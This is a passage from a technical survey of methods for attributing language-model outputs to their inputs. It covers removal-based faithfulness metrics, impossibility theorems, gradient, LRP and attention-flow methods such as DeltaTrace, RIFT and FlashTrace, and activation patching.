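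The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted from work on training data, tests how well attribution scores predict the effect of removing random sources. The experimenter draws random subsets of the sources, adds up the attribution scores in each subset, and runs the model on each subset to get the actual probability of the response. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, so higher is better. In the lease example, the subsets {B, A}, {D, E, C} and {A, C} have true log-probabilities of −5.5, −8.5 and −11.5. The good method's sums are 6.5, 3.5 and 0.5, which rank the subsets in the same order, so the correlation is 1. A method that gave the same five numbers to the sentences in reverse would get −0.5.

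*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a stricter measure, infidelity, which is the average squared error between the predicted and measured changes. The predicted changes therefore have to be the right size as well as in the right order.

### Objections and replies

These tests judge scores by removing text, which can leave a broken sentence like the one in the Dallas example. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes the reliance on such unnatural inputs as the main drawback of common faithfulness tests. *AttributionLab* (2023) demonstrates the problem on image networks designed so that the researchers know which pixels matter. When the researchers changed pixels to values absent from the training data, removal-based tests ranked the attribution methods in a markedly different order from the true one.

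Another way to test token scores is to replace tokens instead of deleting them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses edits intended to keep the input close to what the model normally reads. Jin and colleagues swap a letter for another letter, or a key word for another key word. But the result depends on the substitute. In their data, the effects of two random replacements of the same tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. A method that scores 0.6 against a single replacement may therefore be doing about as well as the test can measure.

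*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead changes the model, training it on masked contexts so that masked text resembles its training data. This meets the validity condition directly, but only a model's developers can do it, and it doesn't help explain existing models.

Methods that score inputs by removing them have an advantage on tests that also remove inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out is an oracle for one of their metrics, the drop in log-probability after removing the top source, because it finds the source whose removal causes the largest drop. Similarly, the scores that minimise infidelity are the solution of a least-squares regression on the same perturbations used to measure it. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) optimises attribution maps for image classifiers against the quality metrics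 themselves. The maps beat seven existing methods by an average of 12% across 12 metrics, but it is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from better explanation and how much from fitting the test.

The circularity matters less if influence means the effect of removing text. Removing text is then the right way to check a method's scores, provided that the test uses removals the method has not already tried. The linear datamodeling score can do this with fresh random subsets. Removal methods also don't always score best on removal tests. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, leave-one-out did worse than their own method, which removes nothing, with a RISE of 0.133 against 0.033. The comparison was somewhat unfair to leave-one-out, which masked whole sentences to save time and so gave every token in a sentence the same score. Leave-one-out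 also misses redundant sentences, as the previous section showed, and a deletion test that removes many sentences in turn can expose this.

A deletion test can also favour a method if both replace tokens in the same way. Liang and colleagues' scores divide up the effect of masking tokens with the end-of-sequence token, and their deletion test masks with the same token. A test that replaced tokens with neutral wording would give more independent evidence.

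**Planted evidence and memory.** Evidence recall assumes that the model used the sentence the experimenter planted. This is safe when the model correctly answers with an arbitrary magic number, because it could hardly have learned that number in training. The assumption is riskier for HotpotQA, because its facts come from Wikipedia and the model may have learned them in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports that removing the selected sentences from Wikipedia biographies had a limited effect for every method tested, and explains this by the model's ability to write plausible text from memory.

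Masking the whole context first is a simple check. If the response remains nearly as likely, as in the Paris example, a method that gives the planted sentence a low score may be right. Such prompts also distort deletion curves, because rescaling divides by the gap in likelihood between the full and masked prompts, and a small gap magnifies noise. *FRInGe* (2026), which applies MAS to image classifiers, excludes images that fail an eligibility condition, and a language test could exclude prompts in the same way.

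The planted sentence is also rarely all that the model used. In the example of the playwright and the composer, an annotator who marks only the sentences with the names would count a high score for "the author of the play" as a mistake. *Explainable AI needs formalization* raises the related problem that Shapley values, integrated gradients and many other methods give weight to inputs with no statistical link to the correct answer. Suppose a model subtracts a background reading from a noisy measurement. The background reading predicts nothing alone, but the model uses it. Giving it weight correctly describes what the model computed, though it would mislead someone looking for causes in the world.

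Different metrics can favor different methods. Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on HotpotQA. AttnLRP had the best recall, finding all the supporting facts in 87.5% of cases, but the worst RISE score, 0.155 against 0.028 for the best method. The sample has only 48 questions, and AttnLRP led the next best method on recall by one question. The two tests also used the scores differently, since recall added up positive scores by sentence while RISE ranked single tokens. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes similar conflicts for image models and cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that can beat leading methods on existing metrics.

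Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, traced one such failure in language models to "soft" metrics, which favor methods that give high scores to everything. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) had objected that comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the selected words alike. Soft sufficiency therefore keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, and soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability. Both measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. On film reviews, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, soft sufficiency kept 80 words on average under random scores and about 20 under several gradient methods. Random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency (here higher is better), compared with 0.089 for integrated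 gradients, and came second only to the method that Huang and Chan propose.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. The paper repeats the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. It compares eight attribution methods with random scores on Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, using three classification and two text-generation datasets.

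Random scores came last on average for both models on corrected sufficiency, as they should, but not on corrected comprehensiveness. For one model, their average comprehensiveness was 0.499, within the eight methods' range of 0.490 to 0.520. For the other, random scores beat three of the eight methods, though the averages for that model depend heavily on one dataset, BoolQ, where values ran from about 1.6 to 2.4 while every other dataset stayed below 1. Huang and Chan's own method had the best comprehensiveness on both models, and no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The methods mostly beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept or removed. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the model needs the surrounding context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

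Some disagreement between metrics is legitimate because they measure different things. With two redundant sentences, either one is sufficient, but only both together are comprehensive. Sufficiency matters for finding a short citation for an answer, and comprehensiveness matters for stopping the model from giving that answer. But a metric is still flawed if random scores do as well on it as real ones, so any comparison should include random scores.

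### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions. The result rests on these premises:

- The method is complete: its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
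- The method is linear: if the model is just a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.
- The inputs can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline lies partly outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
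- The user sees only the scores and has to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near the input.

For any such decision rule, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both are worst cases over the models in question. A coin toss reaches the same limit.

An input can get the same score in two models even when a small change to it moves their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose each model has one input, with baseline 0 and actual value 1. The first model is $f(z) = z$. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 as $z$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at $z = 1$. By completeness, the input gets a score of 1 in both models. But increasing it slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

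A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, all standard, and used the scores to guess whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. None of the networks was a language model.

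The theorem doesn't cover linear models, which all these methods explain correctly, or gradients when the question is about a tiny change. It also doesn't apply when you can run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if an image classifier's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to find more than 90% of cases where it depends on a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms.

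The theorem applies most directly to replacing tokens in a prompt. A token has many possible substitutes, so a score that compares "Dallas" with a mask may give no information about the effect of substituting "Oakland". The theorem doesn't apply as it stands to removing a sentence, because a sentence is either present or absent, with no range of nearby values. But Shapley values are still ambiguous in this case, since two sentences get the same scores whether the output depends on having both or either one is enough. Running the model once without one of the sentences distinguishes these cases.

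*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with a proof checked in the Lean proof language. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" now means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs. Suppose training the same network twice gives two equally accurate models, one relying more on input A and the other on input B. If a ranking is the same for both models, it must either leave A and B unranked or be wrong about one of the models. This is a serious problem for claims about which inputs matter in general. An auditor tracing a response from one fixed model can give up stability across retraining, and the theorem then allows a ranking faithful to that model.

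## Estimating token influence in one pass through the model

Leave-one-out runs the model 1,001 times to score a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Faster methods run it once or a few times and estimate the effect of removing each token. Some work backwards from the target score through the network's calculations, and others rely mainly on the attention weights.

### From slopes to average slopes

Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks, finds how fast the target score $F$ changes with each number inside the model. One backward pass, which costs about as much as two ordinary runs, gives all these slopes at once. Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's embedding $e_i$ by its slope and adds up the products:

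$$A_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

If $F$ were linear, this would exactly equal the change from setting the token's embedding to zero. Since the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, one backward pass covers a response of any length.

But a slope only measures the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is a large change. Suppose a unit in the network computes $h = \min(a, 1)$, and a word in the prompt moves $a$ from 0 to 3, which raises $h$ from 0 to 1. The unit is saturated at $a = 3$, so its slope there is 0 and gradient times input assigns the word no influence. Jin and colleagues compared gradient times input with the measured effects of replacing tokens in synthetic retrieval prompts, and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.33.

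The average slope between 0 and 3 is 1/3, because the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that. Multiplying it by the distance of 3 recovers the full change of 1. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies this idea to the whole network. It moves all the embeddings together in a straight line from a baseline $e^0$ to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

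$$A_i = \sum_k (e_{ik}-e^0_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ik}}\Big|_{e^0+t(e-e^0)}\,dt$$

These scores add up to the difference in $F$ between the actual input and the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Walker and Ewetz use 20, starting from the embedding of the end-of-sequence token. With 20 evenly spaced midpoints, the saturated unit scores 1.05 instead of 1, a good approximation. But the method takes 20 forward and backward passes, and most points on the line match no real token, so the model processes inputs unlike any in its training data.

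Pan and colleagues report that explaining a 5,000-token response with integrated gradients takes over 10 hours. Much of that time comes from treating every generated token as a separate target, which isn't necessary if the goal is to explain the summed log-probability. Researchers still use the method on long texts. For example, *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses it to find which parts of a model's reasoning contributed to its answer, in order to choose what to train on.

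### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each of those shares again, until it reaches the input. The shares in every layer add up to the same total, a rule that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls conservation. In a linear layer, each input gets a share proportional to its contribution. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, those inputs get 7.5 and 2.5.

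For a unit like $\min(a,1)$, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged, so the word in the example above gets its full credit of 1. LRP can be computed in one backward pass with altered slopes, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient.

Attention complicates the division because a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors (the vectors it copies, $x_jW_{OV}$ in the earlier notation), and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance to each. It then sends the weights' half back through the softmax to the token comparisons that produced the weights. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the value vectors.

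Splitting a product's score equally between its two factors makes the input scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with $y = x_1x_2x_3$ and inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which give an output of 24. Computing the product as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in either order, and setting any input to zero reduces the output to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input a score of 8 in both cases.

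You and colleagues also compared the two variants with leave-one-out on BERT, an older language model, using film reviews. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and late layers. AttnLRP does better on deletion and insertion tests, however. They suspect its weaker agreement with leave-one-out comes from its softmax rule, which relies on the local slope. When a head spreads its attention evenly, that slope can be almost uninformative, even if removing a token would change a lot.

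### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, compares two runs instead of using local slopes. The first run uses the original prompt, and the second replaces all the tokens to be explained with end-of-sequence tokens while keeping the response fixed. For each operation in the network, DeltaTrace divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input. This gives the secant slope, which is $(1-0)/(3-0) = 1/3$ for the saturated unit. One backward pass then combines the secant slopes the way backpropagation combines ordinary slopes.

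If $m_i$ is the combined slope that arrives at token $i$'s embedding, the token's score is

$$A_i = \sum_k m_{ik}\,(e_{ik} - e^0_{ik}), \qquad \sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x^0)$$

where $x^0$ is the masked prompt. The scores sum to the measured difference because the rule for each operation reproduces that operation's change exactly, so no credit appears or disappears on the way back.

In attention, the weights $P$ and the values $V$ both change between the runs. DeltaTrace splits the change in their product using the averages of the two runs:

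$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

Suppose a weight goes from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original, and the value it multiplies goes from 1 to 5. The product rises from 0.2 to 3, a change of 2.8. We attribute 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 of this to the change in the value, using the average weight of 0.4, and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the change in the weight, using the average value of 3.

The weight's share then has to pass through the softmax, where a higher weight on one position means lower weights elsewhere. If $m_{p,i}$ is the slope at the weight on position $i$, the slope at the attention score behind it is

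$$m_{z,i} = \ell_i\,(m_{p,i} - \bar{m}_p), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{p_{1,i}-p_{0,i}}{\ln p_{1,i} - \ln p_{0,i}}$$

Here $p_{0,i}$ and $p_{1,i}$ are the weights in the two runs, and $\bar{m}_p$ is the average of the slopes, weighted by $\ell$. A higher attention score therefore helps the response only if reading from that position helps more than reading from the average alternative. Unlike AttnLRP's softmax rule, this rule is exact for the whole change between the runs.

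Scores can add up to the correct total without being divided correctly among the inputs. Like LRP's, DeltaTrace's rule for products depends on the order of multiplication. With a reference of zero, both methods split $x_1x_2x_3$ into 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6. DeltaTrace's scores divide up the effect of masking everything at once, so redundant sentences can share the credit, as they do under the Shapley value. The score of 1 for the saturated unit describes the move from 0 to 3 and doesn't show what happens if $a$ rises to 4.

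### Why an attention weight is not an influence

Attention weights alone don't measure a token's influence on the output, although the model computes them anyway and they seem to show which tokens it uses. A head adds the weight times a value vector, so the size of what it adds also depends on the vector's length. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds 0.5. Whatever the head adds may also make the answer less likely or have no effect on it.

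In later layers, the vector at the "Dallas" position also contains information from earlier tokens, so a large weight on that position doesn't mean that the word "Dallas" mattered. The weights have to sum to one even when no position holds information useful to the head, and the first few tokens tend to get a disproportionate share. You et al. point out that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed patterns in place of learned attention, which suggests that much of their performance comes from other components.

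Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing between layers. It averages the attention matrix $A_\ell$ of each layer over the heads, allows for the residual stream by averaging the result with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the layers together:

$$W_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad \text{rollout}(s) = \big[W_L \cdots W_1\big]_{t,s}$$

Here $s$ is the token to be scored and $t$ is the answer position. The formula sums over all routes from $s$ to $t$, counting each route as the product of its weights. Attention flow, the pipe method from the previous section, uses the same graph.

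Both methods reward tokens for having many routes, and early tokens have vastly more of them. Information can only move forward, so in a network with $L$ layers the number of routes is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

With 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes, and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Jin and colleagues prove that if every link has the same capacity $c$, the flow is $c\,(t-s+1)$, which grows with distance from the answer. Real links have unequal capacities, but this result largely explains why attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of their 384 Qwen3 prompts. The bias towards early tokens was weaker but still strong in Llama 3.2, where flow scores correlated with closeness to the answer at −0.67 to −0.55.

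Their alternative, RIFT (October 2026), considers only the best single route. It treats each entry $c$ of $W_\ell$ as the conductance of a wire, with resistance $1/c$, and scores a token by the route with the lowest total resistance:

$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \Big(\min_{\text{routes } s \to t}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\Big)^{-1}$$

Staying at the same position for one layer adds between 1 and 2 to a path's length. Jumping to another position with an attention weight of $a$ adds $2/a$. In a three-layer network where each stay adds 2, a path with a single jump of weight 0.2 has a length of 14 and a score of 0.071. With a weight of 0.02, the length is 104 and the score is about 0.010. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best paths for all tokens in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor.

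Jin and colleagues tested RIFT more strictly than is usual in this field. After exploring on separate prompts, they fixed the code, sample sizes and success criterion before measuring any effects on the test prompts. RIFT had to beat token distance, rollout and attention flow on each of nine datasets, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. The datasets had 64 prompts each and covered four models with up to 4 billion parameters. Seven used synthetic lookup tasks, such as finding the letter paired with "river" in a list, and two used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

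In each prompt, they chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with random tokens of the same kind. On the synthetic tasks, they measured the change in the gap between the correct letter's logit and the logit of a letter that was never a value in the prompt. On the Wikipedia questions, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They took the average size of the two changes as the token's true influence and tested how well each method ranked the 12 tokens.

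RIFT passed all 27 comparisons, with average rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68, while no baseline got above 0.37. RIFT predicted the effect of replacing a token 77% to 96% as well as the effect of a different replacement for the same token did, so much of the remaining error is noise in the measurements.

Most of this success comes from finding the relevant passage. On the synthetic tasks, marking every token in the relevant records would have scored 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. RIFT's scores also don't depend on the answer being explained, so a token gets the same score whether the question is why the model preferred "Austin" or why it gave "Houston" any probability at all. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, and the answers were single tokens. The best route from the token with the answer was nearly always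 a single jump to the final position. Whether one route is enough for a long response has not been tested.

### Following influence through generated text

Information Flow Routes, which Ferrando and Voita published in 2024, combines the attention weights with the value vectors. At each layer, a position's new vector $y$ is a sum of contributions, and the method scores each contribution $z$ by how much smaller $y$ would be without it:

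$$\text{proximity}(z,y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y-z\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If $y = (3,1)$, a contribution of $(2,0)$ scores 2, while one of $(-2,0)$ scores 0 because removing it would make $y$ larger. Pan and colleagues stress that this measures how much of a token's information reaches the target, which isn't the same as its causal effect.

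For long responses, this approach has to repeat its calculations for every output token, and it assigns most of the credit to the model's own reasoning. Pan and colleagues illustrate the second problem by applying AttnLRP to a retrieval task. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant input tokens that AttnLRP ranked in its top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. These figures come from one example, but the invoices case shows why the pattern should be common.

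Their method, FlashTrace, extends Information Flow Routes in two ways. To save time, it explains the sum of the vectors in a whole stretch of output. The value vector $v_j$ of a source token is the same for every position that reads it, so the token's contribution to a stretch $S$ is

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}\,v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

The program can add up the weights first and multiply by the vector once, even for thousands of output tokens. For a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for Information Flow Routes. Summing makes the scores less precise because opposing contributions can cancel. When many tokens each matter a little, Pan and colleagues advise treating the scores as a rough guide to location.

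FlashTrace also traces the reasoning's credit back to the prompt. It makes the reasoning tokens the new target, weighted by their scores from the first pass. It then multiplies the prompt's new scores by the reasoning's share of the credit and adds them to the prompt's original scores, as in the invoice example. Further passes, or hops, can divide up the remaining credit.

The evidence for these extra hops is weak. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, RISE was 0.127 with no extra hops and 0.128 with one, while MAS went from 0.209 to 0.205. These differences are negligible, though Pan and colleagues describe them as a significant improvement. Information Flow Routes scored 0.146 on RISE on the same task, so explaining the output as a whole apparently made more difference than tracing through the reasoning. A much slower version that traced every reasoning token separately reached 0.116.

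Walker and Ewetz's method of multiplying shares along chains, which they call CAGE, follows every chain to its end. It can use any scoring method to fill a matrix $A$ with the direct influence of each sentence on each later generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales each generated sentence's incoming scores to sum to one. The total influence is then

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

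where $A^2$ covers chains with two links, $A^3$ chains with three, and so on. The sum is finite because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones. Adding up all the routes doesn't favour early prompt sentences as attention flow does, since the graph has no links between prompt sentences. If all direct influences were equal, every prompt sentence would get the same score.

With five scoring methods and four models, CAGE lowered both RISE and MAS in all 40 comparisons on maths problems, by 16% on average. A vision-language example in *Tracing the Evidence* suggests that following only a few strong chains can miss relevant inputs. An officer's cap was relevant to the model's answer, but its image patch ranked 164th of 176 on direct influence and 51st when the method followed the strongest chain. It ranked 2nd when the method added up all the chains. However, CAGE drops negative scores, so it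 doesn't show which text counted against the response. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping these scores made the totals unstable.

### Tracing a claim back over many turns

In a conversation with an AI agent, the chain can run through earlier replies and tool outputs. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline agent tells a customer that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim comes from an earlier reply, in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible based on their health reason and an insurance field in a database record.

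Tokengeist finds such chains by applying an existing attribution method repeatedly. It picks up to three earlier turns that score highest for the claim, then traces each of those turns the same way, up to eight steps back. It stops at messages from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool's output, it goes directly to the turn where the agent called the tool and continues from there.

To test it, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. On the larger of its two parts, the average share of original sources found rose from 18% to 87% with the two best attention-based methods. The fixed link from tool outputs to tool calls adds at most 4 percentage points by itself.

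Tokengeist can use one model to trace a conversation that another model wrote, so it works on agents whose weights are secret. The scores then show which text the tracing model relates to the claim, but the agent may have relied on something else. The benchmark can't show whether it did, because language models wrote the reference answers from the transcripts. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics measure agreement with these annotations, not with the model's internal causes. This may be why simple averages of attention weights score so well on the benchmark, despite the problems described above.

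### How the methods compare

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods: FlashTrace, leave-one-out by sentence, Information Flow Routes, AttnLRP, ReAGent (which replaces words with plausible substitutes) and context length probing (which adds context step by step). They used the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released with FlashTrace. These cover 13 tasks, and all the responses come from Qwen3-8B.

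DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on ten tasks and the lowest MAS on eleven. It lost on RISE in all three tasks that ask for the values of several keys hidden in the text, and on MAS in those with four and eight keys. The table shows these tasks and two reasoning tasks on which DeltaTrace clearly beat FlashTrace:

| Task | RISE: DeltaTrace | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: Information Flow Routes | Recall: DeltaTrace | Recall: FlashTrace |
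|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 67% | 46% |
| Four keys | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 47% | 40% |
| Eight keys | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.371 | 14% | 8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.232 | 0.349 | 0.354 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.070 | 0.128 | 0.146 | – | – |

On the tasks with several keys, DeltaTrace found more of the hidden sentences than any other method, but masking its top tokens lowered the target score more slowly than masking FlashTrace's. This may be because the response also depends on the question, which names the keys. Masking those words lowers the score, but finding them doesn't count towards recall. On a newer hybrid model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace again did worse than FlashTrace on RISE for these three tasks, and slightly worse on a fourth.

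Small choices in the test can reverse the order of the other methods. In a task that involves tracking variables through two assignments, Pan and colleagues reported recall of 14% for Information Flow Routes and 70% for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues used the same examples and 10% cutoff, but ranked only tokens in the main passage and gave FlashTrace three hops. They reported 81% for Information Flow Routes and 72% for FlashTrace, with DeltaTrace highest at 94%. Recall for Information Flow Routes differed by 67 points between the two tests, so a difference of a few points between methods may not mean much.

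Speed no longer separates the two leading methods. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took a total of 11.4 seconds and FlashTrace 12.2, with peak memory of 18.8 and 21.5 gigabytes. The methods do differ in what they need and in what their scores can express:

| Method | Passes for one response | Extra memory as the text grows | Signed scores | Model weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per token or sentence, plus one | None | Yes | None, only token probabilities |
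| Gradient times input, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Stored activations | Yes | Target model |
| Integrated gradients | About 20 forward and backward | Stored activations | Yes | Target model |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 backward | Linear | Yes | Target model |
| Rollout, attention flow, RIFT | 1 forward | Quadratic (all attention weights) | No | Target model |
| Information Flow Routes | 1 forward, then a sweep per output token | Quadratic if it stores attention weights | No | Target model |
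| FlashTrace | 1 forward, then a sweep for the output and one per hop | Quadratic if it stores attention weights | No | Target model |
| CAGE | One run of another method per generated sentence | Depends on that method | No | Depends on that method |
| Tokengeist | One run of another method per traced turn | Depends on that method | No | Any model that can read the transcript |

The column on signs matters most for finding out why a model withheld an answer, because an unsigned method doesn't show whether a passage suppressed the answer or supported it.

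## Tracing influence through activations by patching

A token score can show that "Dallas" mattered for the answer "Austin", but not where in the network the information about Dallas went. To find out, researchers replace activations instead of tokens. In activation patching, a program runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output changes, the activation carries something that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer.

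### The 2022 procedure

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their procedure uses three kinds of run:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" a probability of $P$. The program stores the activations at every position and layer.
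- In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_*$.
- In the corrupted run with restoration, the noise stays, but the program puts back the clean vector $h_i^l$ at one position $i$ and layer $l$. Later layers then compute from it as usual.

The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect of a vector is how much of the probability it brings back:

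$$\text{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{IE}(i,l) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^l} - P_*$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.40 after the restoration. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring this one vector recovers 60% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restoration for every position and layer maps where the fact passes through the network. For a ten-token prompt, this takes 480 restored runs, and Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise.

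They averaged the maps over 1,000 facts that the model knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoration worked well at two sites. One was at the final position in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model reads its prediction there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the vector at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the total effect. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for this vector, which would be a rise of only 6.5 points. The appendix gives the same 15.0% for the MLPs, so it may be a copying slip.)

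To compare MLP and attention layers, they restored the outputs of each type separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also restored a vector while keeping the MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. This fits the idea that MLPs in the middle layers turn a subject's name into facts about the subject. A later section discusses whether these MLPs are the best place to edit a fact.

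Individual facts don't always follow the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not the last one. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the calculation and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the same early site in the newer Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It also found the site in two diffusion language models, where it was weaker and more spread out. Park and Jo divided each fact's indirect effect by its total effect so that models could be compared even if the noise damaged one more than another.

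### Restoring and breaking

Patching also works in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this tests whether the activation is necessary for the answer, whereas copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

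Breaking and restoring activations can give different results, just as the single-part measure and leave-one-out can. If a component needs signals from both A and B, breaking A alone destroys the answer, but restoring A alone does nothing. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but breaking A alone does nothing.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a search that tests components one after another can miss one that the output depends on. If a later component needs both A and B, and the search uses restoring patches, restoring A first doesn't change the output. The search therefore discards A but leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings back the output, so the search keeps only B. If it had started with B, it would have kept only A.

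"Sufficient" also needs qualifying, because a component that restores the output may depend on others to produce its clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Breaking finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Restoring finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it.

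Neither direction of patching tests what the two prompts have in common. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the answer a country. An activation is therefore sufficient or necessary only for the difference between two particular prompts.

### Noise and counterfactual prompts

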